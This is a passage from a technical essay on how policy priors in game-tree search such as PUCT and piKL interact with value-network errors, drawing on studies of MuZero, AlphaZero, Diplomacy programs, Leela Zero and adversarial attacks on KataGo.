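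The theorems about piKL-hedge give only limited guarantees. One bounds the final KL(search‖anchor) by the range of possible scores divided by λ. For a range of 1, the bound is 10 nats when λ is 0.1, but 1,000 nats when λ is 0.001, which rules out almost nothing. Another shows that in a two-player zero-sum game, the result is close to an equilibrium when λ is small. Both theorems assume that the value network's estimates are the true payoffs.

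An anchor to a human-trained policy can help even when the search uses no learned value network. In a test in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, the search estimated the value of a move by playing the game out many times with that policy. The policy alone averaged 8.8 points. When both partners searched, they averaged 20.2 without a penalty for departing from the policy and 23.1 with a small one. Each partner's search assumes that the other follows the policy. The penalty made that assumption more accurate, and the value estimates more reliable, by keeping both partners' play closer to the policy. This differs from steering a search away from a network's errors.

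### Keeping the human anchor through training

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a Diplomacy program, Diplodocus, by self-play. The human anchor stayed fixed during training, unlike AlphaZero's prior. Diplodocus also replaces the single λ with a range of values, from which every player draws at random in each round of the search. The search therefore accounts for opponents who play much like the anchor and others who mostly maximise their score. Diplodocus then chooses its own move with a λ of only 0.0001, except on the first turn.

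In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third on Elo, with average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. DORA, trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13 per cent and came 32nd of 43. The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so the order at the top is uncertain. DORA had been superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which suggests that it did badly with seven players because its play was incompatible with theirs, rather than because its evaluations were bad in general.

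Another program in the tournament, BRBot, was trained to maximise its score against the human-trained policy, with no penalty for departing from that policy in its own moves. It averaged 23 per cent against people. In a separate pool of programs it scored 18 per cent, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute Diplodocus's advantage partly to less overfitting. The human-trained policy makes some very bad moves that real people rarely make, and a program optimised against it learns a strategy that depends on those mistakes. This resembles evaluator exploitation, but the error is in the model of the opponents. Diplodocus avoided it mainly by modelling the other players better. Its own moves were only weakly tied to the anchor policy, because its λ was small enough for a lead of 0.0005 to make up for an anchor probability 100 times smaller.

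Cicero, a later program from the same line of work, also used a form of piKL in training. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) moved the anchored search entirely into training in *DipLLM*. They ran piKL-hedge on positions from games played by an older human-trained network, used that network as the anchor, and fine-tuned a language model to reproduce the resulting policy one unit at a time. The model then played without searching. In a mixed pool at no-press Diplomacy, it scored 23.0 per cent against Cicero's 20.8, with neither program searching. It also scored more than an even share against six copies of Cicero that did search. Xu and colleagues estimate that it needed 1.5 per cent of Cicero's training data. A network can therefore learn what an anchored search would choose, as AlphaZero's policy learns from its own search, but it also learns any mistakes in the search's evaluations.

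### Human-like engines since 2024

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program trained on 91 million human games. Allie uses PUCT with policy and value outputs learned from those games. It also predicts how long a person would think about each position and runs more simulations when the predicted time is longer, with an average of 50. Because λ_N falls as simulations increase, the prior has less influence in those positions.

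In games against people rated around 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search, 2318 with a constant 50 simulations and 2528 with a variable number. Yet its average agreement with human moves barely changed, from 55.7 per cent without search to 55.9 with either search method. Part of the reason is that the average covers players of every level, while search improved predictions mainly for players rated 2300 and above. Average agreement is therefore a coarse measure of how much search changes a program's play.

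KataGo can combine a human policy with an evaluator that was not trained on human games. A July 2024 network on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page predicts the moves of players of different ranks and periods, and the program can run it alongside its normal network. Depending on the settings, KataGo can imitate a weak amateur or play strongly in a human style. According to the release notes for KataGo version 1.15.3, one example configuration aims for play that is "possibly mildly-superhuman" but keeps some human bias. With some of these settings, the number of simulations used to examine a move can differ greatly from the number the selection formula assigns to it. The program can then examine a move thoroughly without becoming more likely to play it, whereas in ordinary PUCT extra visits to a move also make it more likely to be played.

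*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) separates the human policy from the search almost completely. The latest Maia network, Maia-3, proposes its 16 most likely moves, Stockfish evaluates each of them, and a small third network uses those evaluations to adjust Maia's probabilities. The third network learns from data how much weight to give the evaluations, which the constant c controls in PUCT. The human policy limits only the first move, and Stockfish searches the continuations without it. This limit rarely excludes a move a person would play, since even players rated above 3000 chose one of the 16 moves 99.7 per cent of the time.

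For those players, Matilda raised agreement in blitz games from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. For players between 2500 and 2800, its predictions improved by less than 1 per cent on a measure that scores the whole set of probabilities. Carlson's explanation is that Maia already predicts the lower group well and that calculation matters more at the top. But Matilda had Stockfish's evaluations for all positions from players above 2800, and for the lower group it had them only in the slower games, which were about 6 per cent of the total. The small gain in the lower group is therefore weak evidence of how much search would help there. Among the strongest players, the evaluations helped most where the move Maia rated most likely had a tactical refutation and the human avoided that move. In those positions, they improved the predictions by 41 per cent.

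## Whether evaluations are more accurate where the policy would go

The prior can lead a search to more reliable evaluations only if the evaluator makes larger errors away from the kind of play it was trained on. The most direct test of this premise used MuZero, which searches inside a learned model of the game instead of using the rules.

### Unlikely actions in MuZero's learned model

MuZero's model is a neural network that takes the current situation and an action, and predicts the reward and a compressed description of the next situation. This description doesn't have to resemble the real screen or board, as long as it leads to correct rewards, values and policies. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurate the model is for actions the program would not normally take.

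He and colleagues trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout. All three tasks were deterministic, so the same actions from the same state always earned the same reward. They could therefore run any series of actions in both the real task and the model. They defined the prediction error as the absolute difference between the two discounted reward totals.

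The model was almost exact over short stretches of actions that MuZero chose after searching. Its errors grew as the stretches lengthened to 10 steps, or 5 in Breakout, so it was imperfect even on the kind of play it was trained on.

The main test started from states the agents reached in their own play. From each one, He and colleagues evaluated every possible series of 8 actions in Cart Pole (256 series, since it has two actions) and of 4 actions in the other two tasks. They ranked the series by how likely the agent was to choose them and averaged the errors at each rank. In all three tasks, the error rose as the series became less likely. The pattern seemed to get stronger with training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became more predictable. Every series began in a familiar state, so a few unusual actions were enough to make the model less accurate. A tree search is in the same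 situation when it starts from an ordinary position and tries an unusual line.

He and colleagues also tested each agent's model on policies from other stages of its training, and each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps. Errors far from trained play can therefore make good plans look bad as well as bad plans look good, and a search held near the prior won't find those good plans either.

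### Searching the model with a uniform prior

To see how these errors affect a search, He and colleagues ran MuZero's tree search with its usual prior and with a uniform one, both in the learned model and in an exact simulator of the task. They call the search with a uniform prior free search. The simulator provides a control that a simple comparison of playing strength lacks. A uniform prior spreads simulations thinly in both, so if thin search were the only problem, free search should fall behind the usual search by about as much in the simulator as in the model.

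| Task | Free search in the learned model | Search with the prior in the learned model | Did removing the prior cost more in the model than in the simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Partly works, but much worse than in the simulator | Beats the policy alone | Yes |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Beats the policy alone | Yes |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Doesn't beat the policy alone | No |

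In the simulator, the advantage of having a prior shrank quickly as the number of simulations grew, but in the learned model it did not. This makes sense if the prior was protecting the search from the model's errors, because extra simulations in a faulty model repeat its mistakes. Breakout fits this explanation less well. Search without the prior failed there too, but removing the prior did no more damage in the model than in the simulator, so too little search may explain much of that failure.

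For Cart Pole, He and colleagues also tested the mechanism, using agents that had completed 2,000 of their 100,000 training steps. Compared with a uniform prior, the usual prior kept the visit distribution closer to the policy, measured by KL(prior‖search), the same direction of KL that PUCT's penalty uses. The model's errors on the lines that the search simulated were also smaller. From this, He and colleagues conclude that MuZero's prior both speeds up the search and keeps it where the model is more accurate.

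This is good evidence for the premise in MuZero, but it applies only partly to AlphaZero. When the search in the experiment reached a new state, it played random actions inside the learned model and added up the predicted rewards instead of using MuZero's value network. The experiment therefore tested errors in the model, not in an evaluator. The agent also wouldn't choose most of these random actions, so even the search with the usual prior based its evaluations partly on regions where the model was less reliable. Removing the prior might do less harm with a working value network.

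AlphaZero also has the exact rules, so its search still reaches the correct position after ten unusual moves, and only the evaluation of that position can be wrong. MuZero's model can add an error at every step. The tasks were also small, with few actions, and the networks for the two control tasks had layers of only 16 or 64 units. Larger networks may generalise better to unlikely actions.

He and colleagues report the size of the errors but not whether they were overestimates or underestimates, and they did not measure how far the chosen actions fell short of their predicted rewards. The experiment therefore shows that unconstrained search in the model fails for reasons beyond spreading its simulations too thinly, but it does not show directly that the search chose overrated actions.

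### AlphaZero's evaluator in solved games

Testing a value network exactly requires knowing the true value of each position, which is possible only in games that computers have solved. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) first compared AlphaZero's estimate with the true value of every legal position in tic-tac-toe. The program learned to play perfectly with search, but in about 4 per cent of positions its value estimate had a squared error above 3, out of a maximum of 4. There the network strongly predicted a loss when the true result was a win, or the reverse.

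The errors were largest in positions that the training games had rarely or never visited. Another version of the program, which began each training game from a random legal position, made no errors that large. This suggests that the ordinary program's worst errors came from gaps in its training data, because a network trained the same way on all the positions could evaluate them well. The result supports the premise more directly than MuZero does, since it concerns a value network in a game with exact rules. But a program can visit every position in tic-tac-toe, which is impossible in chess or Go.

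For two larger games, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, Grupen and colleagues had a trained program play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move its search rated least likely. They found 10,241 endgame positions with a squared error above 1 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, averaging 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, averaging 2.36. Many badly misjudged positions therefore exist far from trained play, but we can't tell how much more common they are there, because the paper gives no matching count for normal games and no total number of positions examined. Games in which both sides always play the least likely move are also much stranger than anything a PUCT search would examine in depth.

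Grupen and colleagues also report that AlphaZero's policy and value outputs are inconsistent with each other in many positions. Training doesn't require them to be consistent, because the loss has a separate term for each. To measure the inconsistency, they converted the value estimates after each legal move into a second policy, with probabilities proportional to exp(value), and calculated KL(search‖value-based policy).

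This measure exaggerates the disagreement. Suppose one of ten moves wins, the other nine lose, and the network values all ten correctly. Because exp(1) is only about seven times exp(−1), the value-based policy gives the winning move a probability of 45 per cent. A search that always plays the winning move would score 0.80, even though neither output is wrong. The averages for the badly misjudged positions were 1.41 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 0.98 in Connect Four. The program that started from random positions also had more misalignment than ordinary AlphaZero, even though its values were much better.

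Some of the contradictions are real, including cases where the policy picks a winning move but the value output predicts a loss. These cases aren't evaluator exploitation, because the program gains nothing from underrating its own position.

To reduce both problems, Grupen and colleagues had the program choose some training moves by value estimate alone. They also added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, choosing the copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's. On the badly misjudged positions, average squared error fell by 55 per cent in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 45 per cent in Connect Four. Choosing by value probably helps because it leads training games into positions that the network overrates, and the results then correct its estimates.

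### Errors that get past the prior

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, compared AlphaZero's evaluator with one trained without a policy network or tree search. Their alternative, approximate value iteration (AVI), looks one move ahead and trains each position's value towards the best value it finds. During training, it picks a random move 30 per cent of the time. The tests used Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board, and exact solvers supplied the true values.

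On positions from random play, AVI's evaluations were more accurate than AlphaZero's in both games. Giving AlphaZero up to 512 simulations per move in training narrowed the gap but didn't close it. This is consistent with AlphaZero's evaluator being weak on positions unlike those in its own games. AVI's random moves would have given its evaluator more training on such positions. But the two methods also learn from different targets, so the random moves may not be the reason.

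A second experiment kept AlphaZero's prior and search but replaced its evaluator with AVI's. Against a perfect opponent, the combination made fewer losing or drawing mistakes than AlphaZero at every search length in both games. The same replacement made MiniZero's programs for Othello and 9×9 Go stronger at 200 simulations per move. Some of the evaluation errors that weakened AlphaZero's play must therefore have been in positions that its prior led the search to.

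AVI can also play without a prior, by evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the best. The optimizer's curse should do the most harm here, since there are up to 49 moves to choose from in Hex. Against AlphaZero with 512 simulations, AVI scored 0.38 in Hex and −0.09 in Connect Four, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to 1 (winning every game). So in small games, a sufficiently accurate evaluator doesn't need a policy to protect it from the optimizer's curse. AVI lost to MiniZero's search in Othello and 9×9 Go, but AVI looked only one move ahead, so those losses don't show that it was choosing overrated moves.

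### How training data decide where the evaluator is accurate

AlphaGo's developers deliberately trained its value network on positions that its policy would rarely reach. Each of more than 30 million training positions came from a separate game, which Silver and colleagues generated as follows:

1. They drew a move number between 1 and 450 at random.
2. The human-trained policy network played both sides up to the move before that.
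3. The program then played one legal move chosen uniformly at random.
4. The stronger self-play policy finished the game.

The training data included only the position right after the random move, along with the final result. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so the random move was usually one that the policy would almost never choose. AlphaGo's evaluator was therefore trained on many positions that were one odd move away from ordinary play and were followed by strong play from both sides, but on far fewer that came after two odd moves in a row.

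Silver and colleagues say they used noisier play to make the training data more diverse. They didn't compare the evaluator's accuracy after likely and unlikely moves, but this training should have reduced any difference after a single move. The premise that evaluations are more accurate where the policy would go is therefore probably weaker for AlphaGo than for AlphaZero. This matters when interpreting the test, covered later, of AlphaGo's strength without its policy network.

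AlphaZero learns its values only from positions that occur in its own games. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* argues that this is a problem because the search needs accurate values for every position in its tree, and most of those never occur in a game. AlphaZero also starts every self-play game from the same position and chooses moves at random only near the beginning. In the paper's Connect Four runs, it stopped choosing moves at random after 10 moves, and the number of different positions it visited at each depth began to fall sharply from there.

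The proposed remedy, Go-Exploit, starts many training games from an archive of earlier positions. One version of the archive holds positions that occurred in games, and another holds positions that only the search examined. By the end of training, Go-Exploit's variants won 59 to 64 per cent of games against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64 to 67 per cent in 9×9 Go.

The paper also measured how well each value network predicted the results of further play. The table shows the mean squared error for AlphaZero and for the Go-Exploit variant that used recent search positions.

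| | Connect Four, game positions | Connect Four, search positions | 9×9 Go, game positions | 9×9 Go, search positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 0.196 | 0.161 | 0.293 | 0.244 |
| Go-Exploit | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.241 | 0.172 |

AlphaZero's error was lower on search positions than on self-play positions. This seems to contradict the argument for Go-Exploit, but the two errors can't be compared directly because the self-play games had added randomness and the games continued from search positions did not. Random moves make results harder to predict.

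Go-Exploit's evaluation error in Connect Four was 23 per cent lower than AlphaZero's on game positions and 33 per cent lower on search positions. In Go, the reductions were 18 and 30 per cent. The reductions may be larger on search positions because AlphaZero's evaluator was weaker there, or because more of the error on game positions comes from randomness that no evaluator can predict. Go-Exploit also had the advantage of shorter games, so it completed about twice as many for the same amount of training and learned from more independent results.

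*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* describes a more targeted method that KataGo uses. KataGo sometimes returns to an early position in a game, draws several legal moves at random, and continues from the one with the highest value estimate. This is a good way to find a move that the network overrates, and the rest of the game then provides evidence of the move's real value. In Connect Four, adding KataGo's ways of varying its training games to AlphaZero sped up learning slightly, but less than Go-Exploit did.

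*Search-contempt* (2025) describes the same gap in chess. PUCT seldom visits positions that look slightly bad at first, so they drop out of self-play even when the network badly misjudges them. The paper proposes a modified search that seeks out such positions so that the next round of training can correct the errors. Its example is one position from a self-play game, which isn't enough to show how common these errors are, but the mechanism is plausible. A low prior keeps a move out of the search, so the positions after it don't appear in the training games and the value network never learns to evaluate them. The prior may therefore help create the difference in accuracy that makes it useful.

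### Evidence from chess and Go

No published study appears to have measured how the size of a value network's errors varies with a move's prior in chess or full-size Go. The available evidence comes from particular kinds of position, and some of it counts against the idea that evaluations are more accurate for moves with high priors.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black has to save a group of stones with a rare pattern called *ishinoshita*, letting White capture some stones and then capturing White's stones in return. The network got some positions in this problem completely wrong, and in one it gave White a value of 0.99. The paper suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data. If so, the errors fit the premise that evaluations are more accurate where the policy would go, but this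 is only one problem from a book of difficult ones.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, provide the closest evidence from chess. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of an Lc0 network finds the winning move but the final policy output gives another move a higher probability. Most of the winning moves begin a sacrifice. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, the same network's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's choice, so the values were usually right about moves that the policy had underrated.

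In one puzzle, contrary to the expected pattern, the value output was more accurate after the move the policy rated less likely. The policy gave a winning rook sacrifice a probability of 12 per cent and a safer rook check 40 per cent. The value output correctly predicted a win after the sacrifice. After the check, it gave a 74 per cent chance of losing, although Stockfish evaluated that position as about even.

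Moves with very low priors can also be easy to evaluate when they are plain blunders. In another puzzle, White could force checkmate by sacrificing the queen, and 36 of the other legal moves had priors of about 0.2 per cent each. The value output and Stockfish both gave an almost certain loss after every one of them. The average error across all low-prior moves could therefore be small even if the errors on the few that matter are large.

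These puzzles can't show how reliable the evaluator is on unlikely moves in general, because each has a known winning move and Sandmann and colleagues kept only those where the network also found the player's later moves. To assess evaluator exploitation, we need to know how often an unlikely move that the network rates highly is good. Suppose 1 in 500 unlikely moves is better than the favourite, and the network recognises 97 per cent of those but wrongly rates 1 per cent of the others above the favourite. Out of 50,000 unlikely moves, it would correctly rate 97 above the favourite and wrongly rate 499 above it, so about five in six of those ratings would be mistakes.

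Chess endgames would allow a direct test, because databases give the true result of every position with up to seven pieces. Researchers could take positions from a program's games, group the legal moves by prior, and record how often the network rates a losing or drawing move above a winning one. They would need to repeat the test several moves deeper, since a search uses evaluations from the whole tree.

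## When a low prior hides the opponent's best reply

PUCT also applies the prior at the opponent's turns, where it searches for the reply that is worst for the program. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes how, after finding a dangerous reply, the search lowers its estimate of the move that allowed it and gives more visits to a safer one. A low prior delays this correction because the search has to try the reply first.

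Whether the delay helps or harms depends on whose move it is and whether the move is really good.

| Unlikely move | If the value network overrates it | If it really is strong |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own | The program avoids a bad choice | The program misses a chance |
| The opponent's reply | The program keeps a good move it might have rejected | The program's previous move looks better than it is |

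The claim about the prior concerns the program's own overrated moves, but the greatest danger comes from the opponent's strong replies. The program plays whichever move looks best, so it tends to pick moves whose refutations the search hasn't tried. This resembles the optimizer's curse, but here the policy network can cause the overrating by giving a refutation a low prior.

### A refutation with a prior of 0.001

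Suppose a program is choosing between two moves, A and B. A is worth 0.1 to the program. B loses to one reply, R, after which the position is worth -0.8 to the program. After any other reply, it is worth 0.3. The value network fails to account for R and rates the position after B at 0.3. The policy network gives R a prior of 0.001 and another reply, the favourite, a prior of 0.8. As before, c is 1.25 and an untried move has a default value 0.2 below the favourite's. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the search always follows whichever of A and B has the higher average.

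| Simulations | State of the search | Move the program would play |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | R has no visits and B averages 0.3 | B |
| 27,200 | R gets its first visit | B |
| 33,200 | B's average has fallen to A's 0.1 | B |
| 66,400 | A has as many visits as B | A from here on |

The figure of 27,200 visits before R is first tried comes from the first-visit formula with the favourite's bonus included. After that, nearly every visit to B continues with R, but B's average already contains 27,200 evaluations of 0.3, so it takes another 6,000 visits to fall to A's level. A then has to catch up with B in visits. R would need a prior of about 0.011 for a search of 800 simulations to get through all these stages.

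If the unlikely move had been the program's own and the value network had overrated it, the same wait would have protected the program.

The wait would be much shorter with AlphaGo Zero's default value of 0 for untried moves. In the example, the opponent's ordinary replies are worth -0.3 to the opponent, so every untried reply looks better than the ordinary ones. The search tries each untried reply once, and in a typical chess position it reaches R within about 50 visits. If untried moves count as losses, reaching R takes more than 300,000 visits. A default of 0 therefore exposes refutations quickly when the program seems to be ahead, while still delaying the program's own odd moves. When the program seems to be behind, the same default delays refutations and makes the search try the program's own odd moves early.

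Even a perfect value network would not remove the problem. Suppose it correctly rated the position after B at -0.8. If the search returns to B five times and tries only ordinary replies, each correctly rated at 0.3, B's average rises to about 0.12 and overtakes A's. The search then prefers the losing move because none of those five visits tried R.

Self-play gives the policy network some chance to learn about R. If B occurs in a training game, the opponent's next search starts from the position after B, with random noise added to the priors there. R is more likely to stay hidden if B rarely occurs in training, or if R looks bad until the search goes several moves deeper.

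### Move 78

The most famous unexpected reply to a Go program is Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game of his March 2016 match against AlphaGo. Lee, one of the world's strongest players, wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. AlphaGo went on to lose that game, but won the other four. Google's account of the match gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. This figure presumably comes from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned to predict human moves.

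If c is 5, as published for AlphaGo, the favourite's prior is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2, a reply this unlikely gets its first visit after about 176,000 visits to the position before it. AlphaGo therefore probably chose move 77 with little or no analysis of move 78. Once Lee had played move 78, its prior no longer mattered, because the next search started from the resulting position.

The surprise could still have left AlphaGo with less stored analysis, since a program that keeps its tree between turns has few or no visits to reuse after an unexpected reply. AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to answer move 78, so it apparently didn't think longer to compensate.

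According to WGBH's *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said during the match that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. He said the value network gave AlphaGo about a 70 per cent chance of winning at move 79, and that its estimate fell sharply only at move 87. A low prior on the opponent's unexpected move can't explain this misjudgement, because it lasted for several moves after that move was on the board.

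Move 78 may not have refuted AlphaGo's earlier play. Solomon and Kirby argued in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that Black had a stronger answer, which threatened to capture Lee's stone from below. It wasn't easy to find, since a professional commentator said he had missed it while watching. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness and that the program would now keep Black's advantage after move 78. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) likewise reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead for Black.

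In 2018, a Go player set up the same position in Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Leela Zero never explored move 78 in about 5 million playouts from the position before it. With the gap and c of the earlier examples, that would mean a prior below about 0.00007. When the player made the move anyway, Leela Zero chose the same replies as AlphaGo up to move 83. The player then let it finish the game against itself, with 2 million playouts per move, and Black won.

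This example shows how long a prior can exclude a move, but it isn't clear that the exclusion did any harm, since the move may not have been good. The final result is weak evidence of the move's quality, because it was a single game and the same network played both sides. The test also suggests that part of the difficulty was finding the answer to move 78, since Leela Zero, like AlphaGo, missed the reply from below even when it could search directly from the position where it was needed.

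### Move 37

In the second game, AlphaGo itself played a move to which its policy network gave a very low probability. Google puts the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, the same figure as for move 78. This time the search visited the move enough times for AlphaGo to play it.

Move 37 was different partly because it was a choice at the root, which every simulation passes through. The size of the value gap also matters. With no gap, the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.0001 after about 8,000 simulations instead of 176,000, or after about 3,000 if the favourite's prior is 0.3 instead of 0.8.

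Move 37 shows that a program can play a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 if the search is long enough and the evaluations favour it. AlphaGo won that game and commentators admired the move, but the search would have promoted an equally unlikely move in the same way if the value network had overrated it. PUCT can't check a high evaluation except by collecting more evaluations, and these will reveal an error only if the search finds the opponent's good replies and rates them correctly.

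### Opponents that learn where KataGo fails

Lee had to find a difficult position during a game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes programs trained to find such positions by playing a fixed copy of KataGo many times. The best-known of these attackers gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Human amateurs can beat this attacker, so it does not win through general skill at Go.

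The attacker also searches, but it draws KataGo's moves directly from KataGo's policy network instead of running KataGo's full search. This takes little compute and predicts KataGo's moves well enough for the attack. Simulating the full search did not improve the final attacker's results against KataGo at up to 128 visits per move. A prior that keeps search close to trained play may also make the program easier for an opponent to predict.

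An earlier attacker had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, so Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes. The attacker that captures rings of stones won all 1,048 of its games against this defended version when KataGo played without search. With 4,096 visits per move, the defended version still lost 95.7 per cent of games. Standard KataGo, without the rule, lost 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits and 72 per cent at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 50 games, but it is enough to show that very long searches don't remove the weakness.

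A low prior on a single reply probably wouldn't hide it from a search this large. KataGo's c is 1.1, so with a gap of 0.2, the search should try any reply with a prior above about 0.00006 at a position with 10 million visits. The search can miss a series of replies much more easily. To capture the ring, the attacker must fill the empty points next to it one at a time, and each of these moves looks pointless if the program evaluates the ring as safe. By the earlier arithmetic, finding two moves with priors of 0.01 each can take about 17 million visits if the first looks bad until the search finds the second. This is a plausible explanation for why the attack still works at 10 million visits, although the win rates alone don't prove it.

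KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues retrained it into new versions that worked (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2025). They also trained a separate series of KataGo networks through nine rounds of attack and defence, then attacked the last one. The table compares how well some of these attacks work when KataGo searches longer. The December 2023 figure at 65,536 visits comes from the team's game records page, *Positional adversarial training*.

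| Attack | KataGo network | Wins with a shorter search | Wins with a longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ring attack | Standard, 2022 | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| Retrained ring attack | December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| New ring attack | After nine rounds of defence | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |

Another retrained attacker, using a larger ring, still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Search reduces the success of all these attacks, but the number of visits needed varies greatly, even though a human can deal with the different rings in much the same way.

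### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found another attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't use a ring. KataGo places two stones where the attacker can capture them, for no benefit. It then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. The attacker sets up the position so that capturing the two stones rescues a large group that should have died. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but it worked much less well against longer searches.

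KataGo's author describes the weakness as a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and the value outputs. Search corrects this blind spot more easily than the one for the slow capture of a ring, because a shorter line needs fewer visits. He also found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the repetition rule, although the rule decides who wins. His best guess is that the rule matters so rarely in training that the network hadn't learned to recognise the positions where it does.

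Attempts by Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, fit this account. He won with the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit per move. Several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. *Positional adversarial training* reports that players could set up the right positions, but KataGo no longer offered the gift. The page suggests that the trained attacker also balances the value of moves elsewhere on the board, so that KataGo spends too few visits near the gift to find the disaster. If so, the attacker exploits how PUCT divides its visits as well as the network's errors.

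### Whether the policy or the value network is at fault

The first attack that Wang and colleagues found, which made KataGo pass too soon, comes closest to exploiting a pure policy error. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. When KataGo used 8 visits, the attack's win rate fell to 15 per cent, though it rose back to 88 per cent if the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly. The policy network gave the early pass too high a probability, and even a little search could often correct that.

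The ring attack also involves errors in the value network. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The policy and value outputs share most of their network, so a failure to recognise the danger can affect both. Wu, KataGo's author, examined three other independently trained Go programs, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and found that their policy and value predictions were also badly wrong in such positions.

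Wu theorizes that the networks learn to count a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, by passing counts from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts can circle back, so the same liberties are counted again. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the other features, the error disappeared. He estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

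Wu thought that convolutional networks might be especially prone to this error because they pass information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A ring attack beat it too. Convolution may still contribute to KataGo's weakness, but the result shows that a network can have the weakness without it. The rarity of these positions in training remains a likely cause, and it would make the policy and the value network wrong about the same positions.

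That combination removes both ways the search could recover. If only the policy were wrong, the search would eventually try the refutation and the value network would evaluate it correctly. If only the value network were wrong, the search would follow the policy through the strongest replies until it reached the capture, where the loss is much easier to detect. When both are wrong, the search reaches the strong replies late and may then misjudge them. A direct comparison would involve recording the priors and visits of the capturing moves, forcing the search to try them, and checking how soon the value estimate fell.

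### Solved endgames

Endgames with known solutions show more exactly what a longer search fixes. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tests KataGo on Go endgames that a solver can solve exactly because the remaining fights don't affect one another. In each of 22 original problems, White moves first and can win by half a point. The strong network's policy alone chose a winning move in 58.2 per cent of cases on average, and a 100-visit search raised this to 73.6 per cent.

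Husna and Müller then repeatedly doubled the number of visits, up to 102,400. With the strong network, the success rate rose at first and then began to fall. If the only problem had been low priors on winning moves and refutations, more visits should usually have helped. The decline suggests that the search was also finding moves that the network overrated.

In their problem C.3, for example, the only winning move is K1. The search first favours other moves, including J13, which has a high prior. F11, a losing move, starts with a low prior, but after 25,600 visits it receives almost every visit. KataGo estimates White's chance of winning at less than 40 per cent after any move and never evaluates K1 as winning.

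The low prior on F11 delayed an overrated move, as the claim about the prior predicts. The delay didn't help here, because the moves KataGo preferred earlier also lose. F11 can keep a high average only if the search either misses Black's best replies or visits them and misjudges the resulting positions. The visit counts can't show which happened, because they cover only White's moves.

In a modified version of problem C.11, KataGo begins to favor the winning move, P9, after 1,600 visits, but as the search continues, P9's value falls and KataGo switches to C5, a losing move. Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo can't distinguish winning moves from losing ones in this position because the losing moves keep high estimated chances of winning. This suggests that the problem lies in the value network. They also cite an earlier comparison of Lc0 with chess endgame databases, in which a small search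 sometimes replaced the policy's correct move with a wrong one.

These problems are unusually hard for a value network, because half a point decides the game and many moves look almost equally good. In easier positions from the solver's own games, KataGo with 100 visits chose a winning move 98.3 per cent of the time. When KataGo, with 500 visits per move, played such positions out against the solver, it kept the win in 90.8 per cent. The second figure is lower, as one would expect, because KataGo has to choose correctly several times in a row and one mistake is enough to lose.

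### An attempt to make PUCT look sooner

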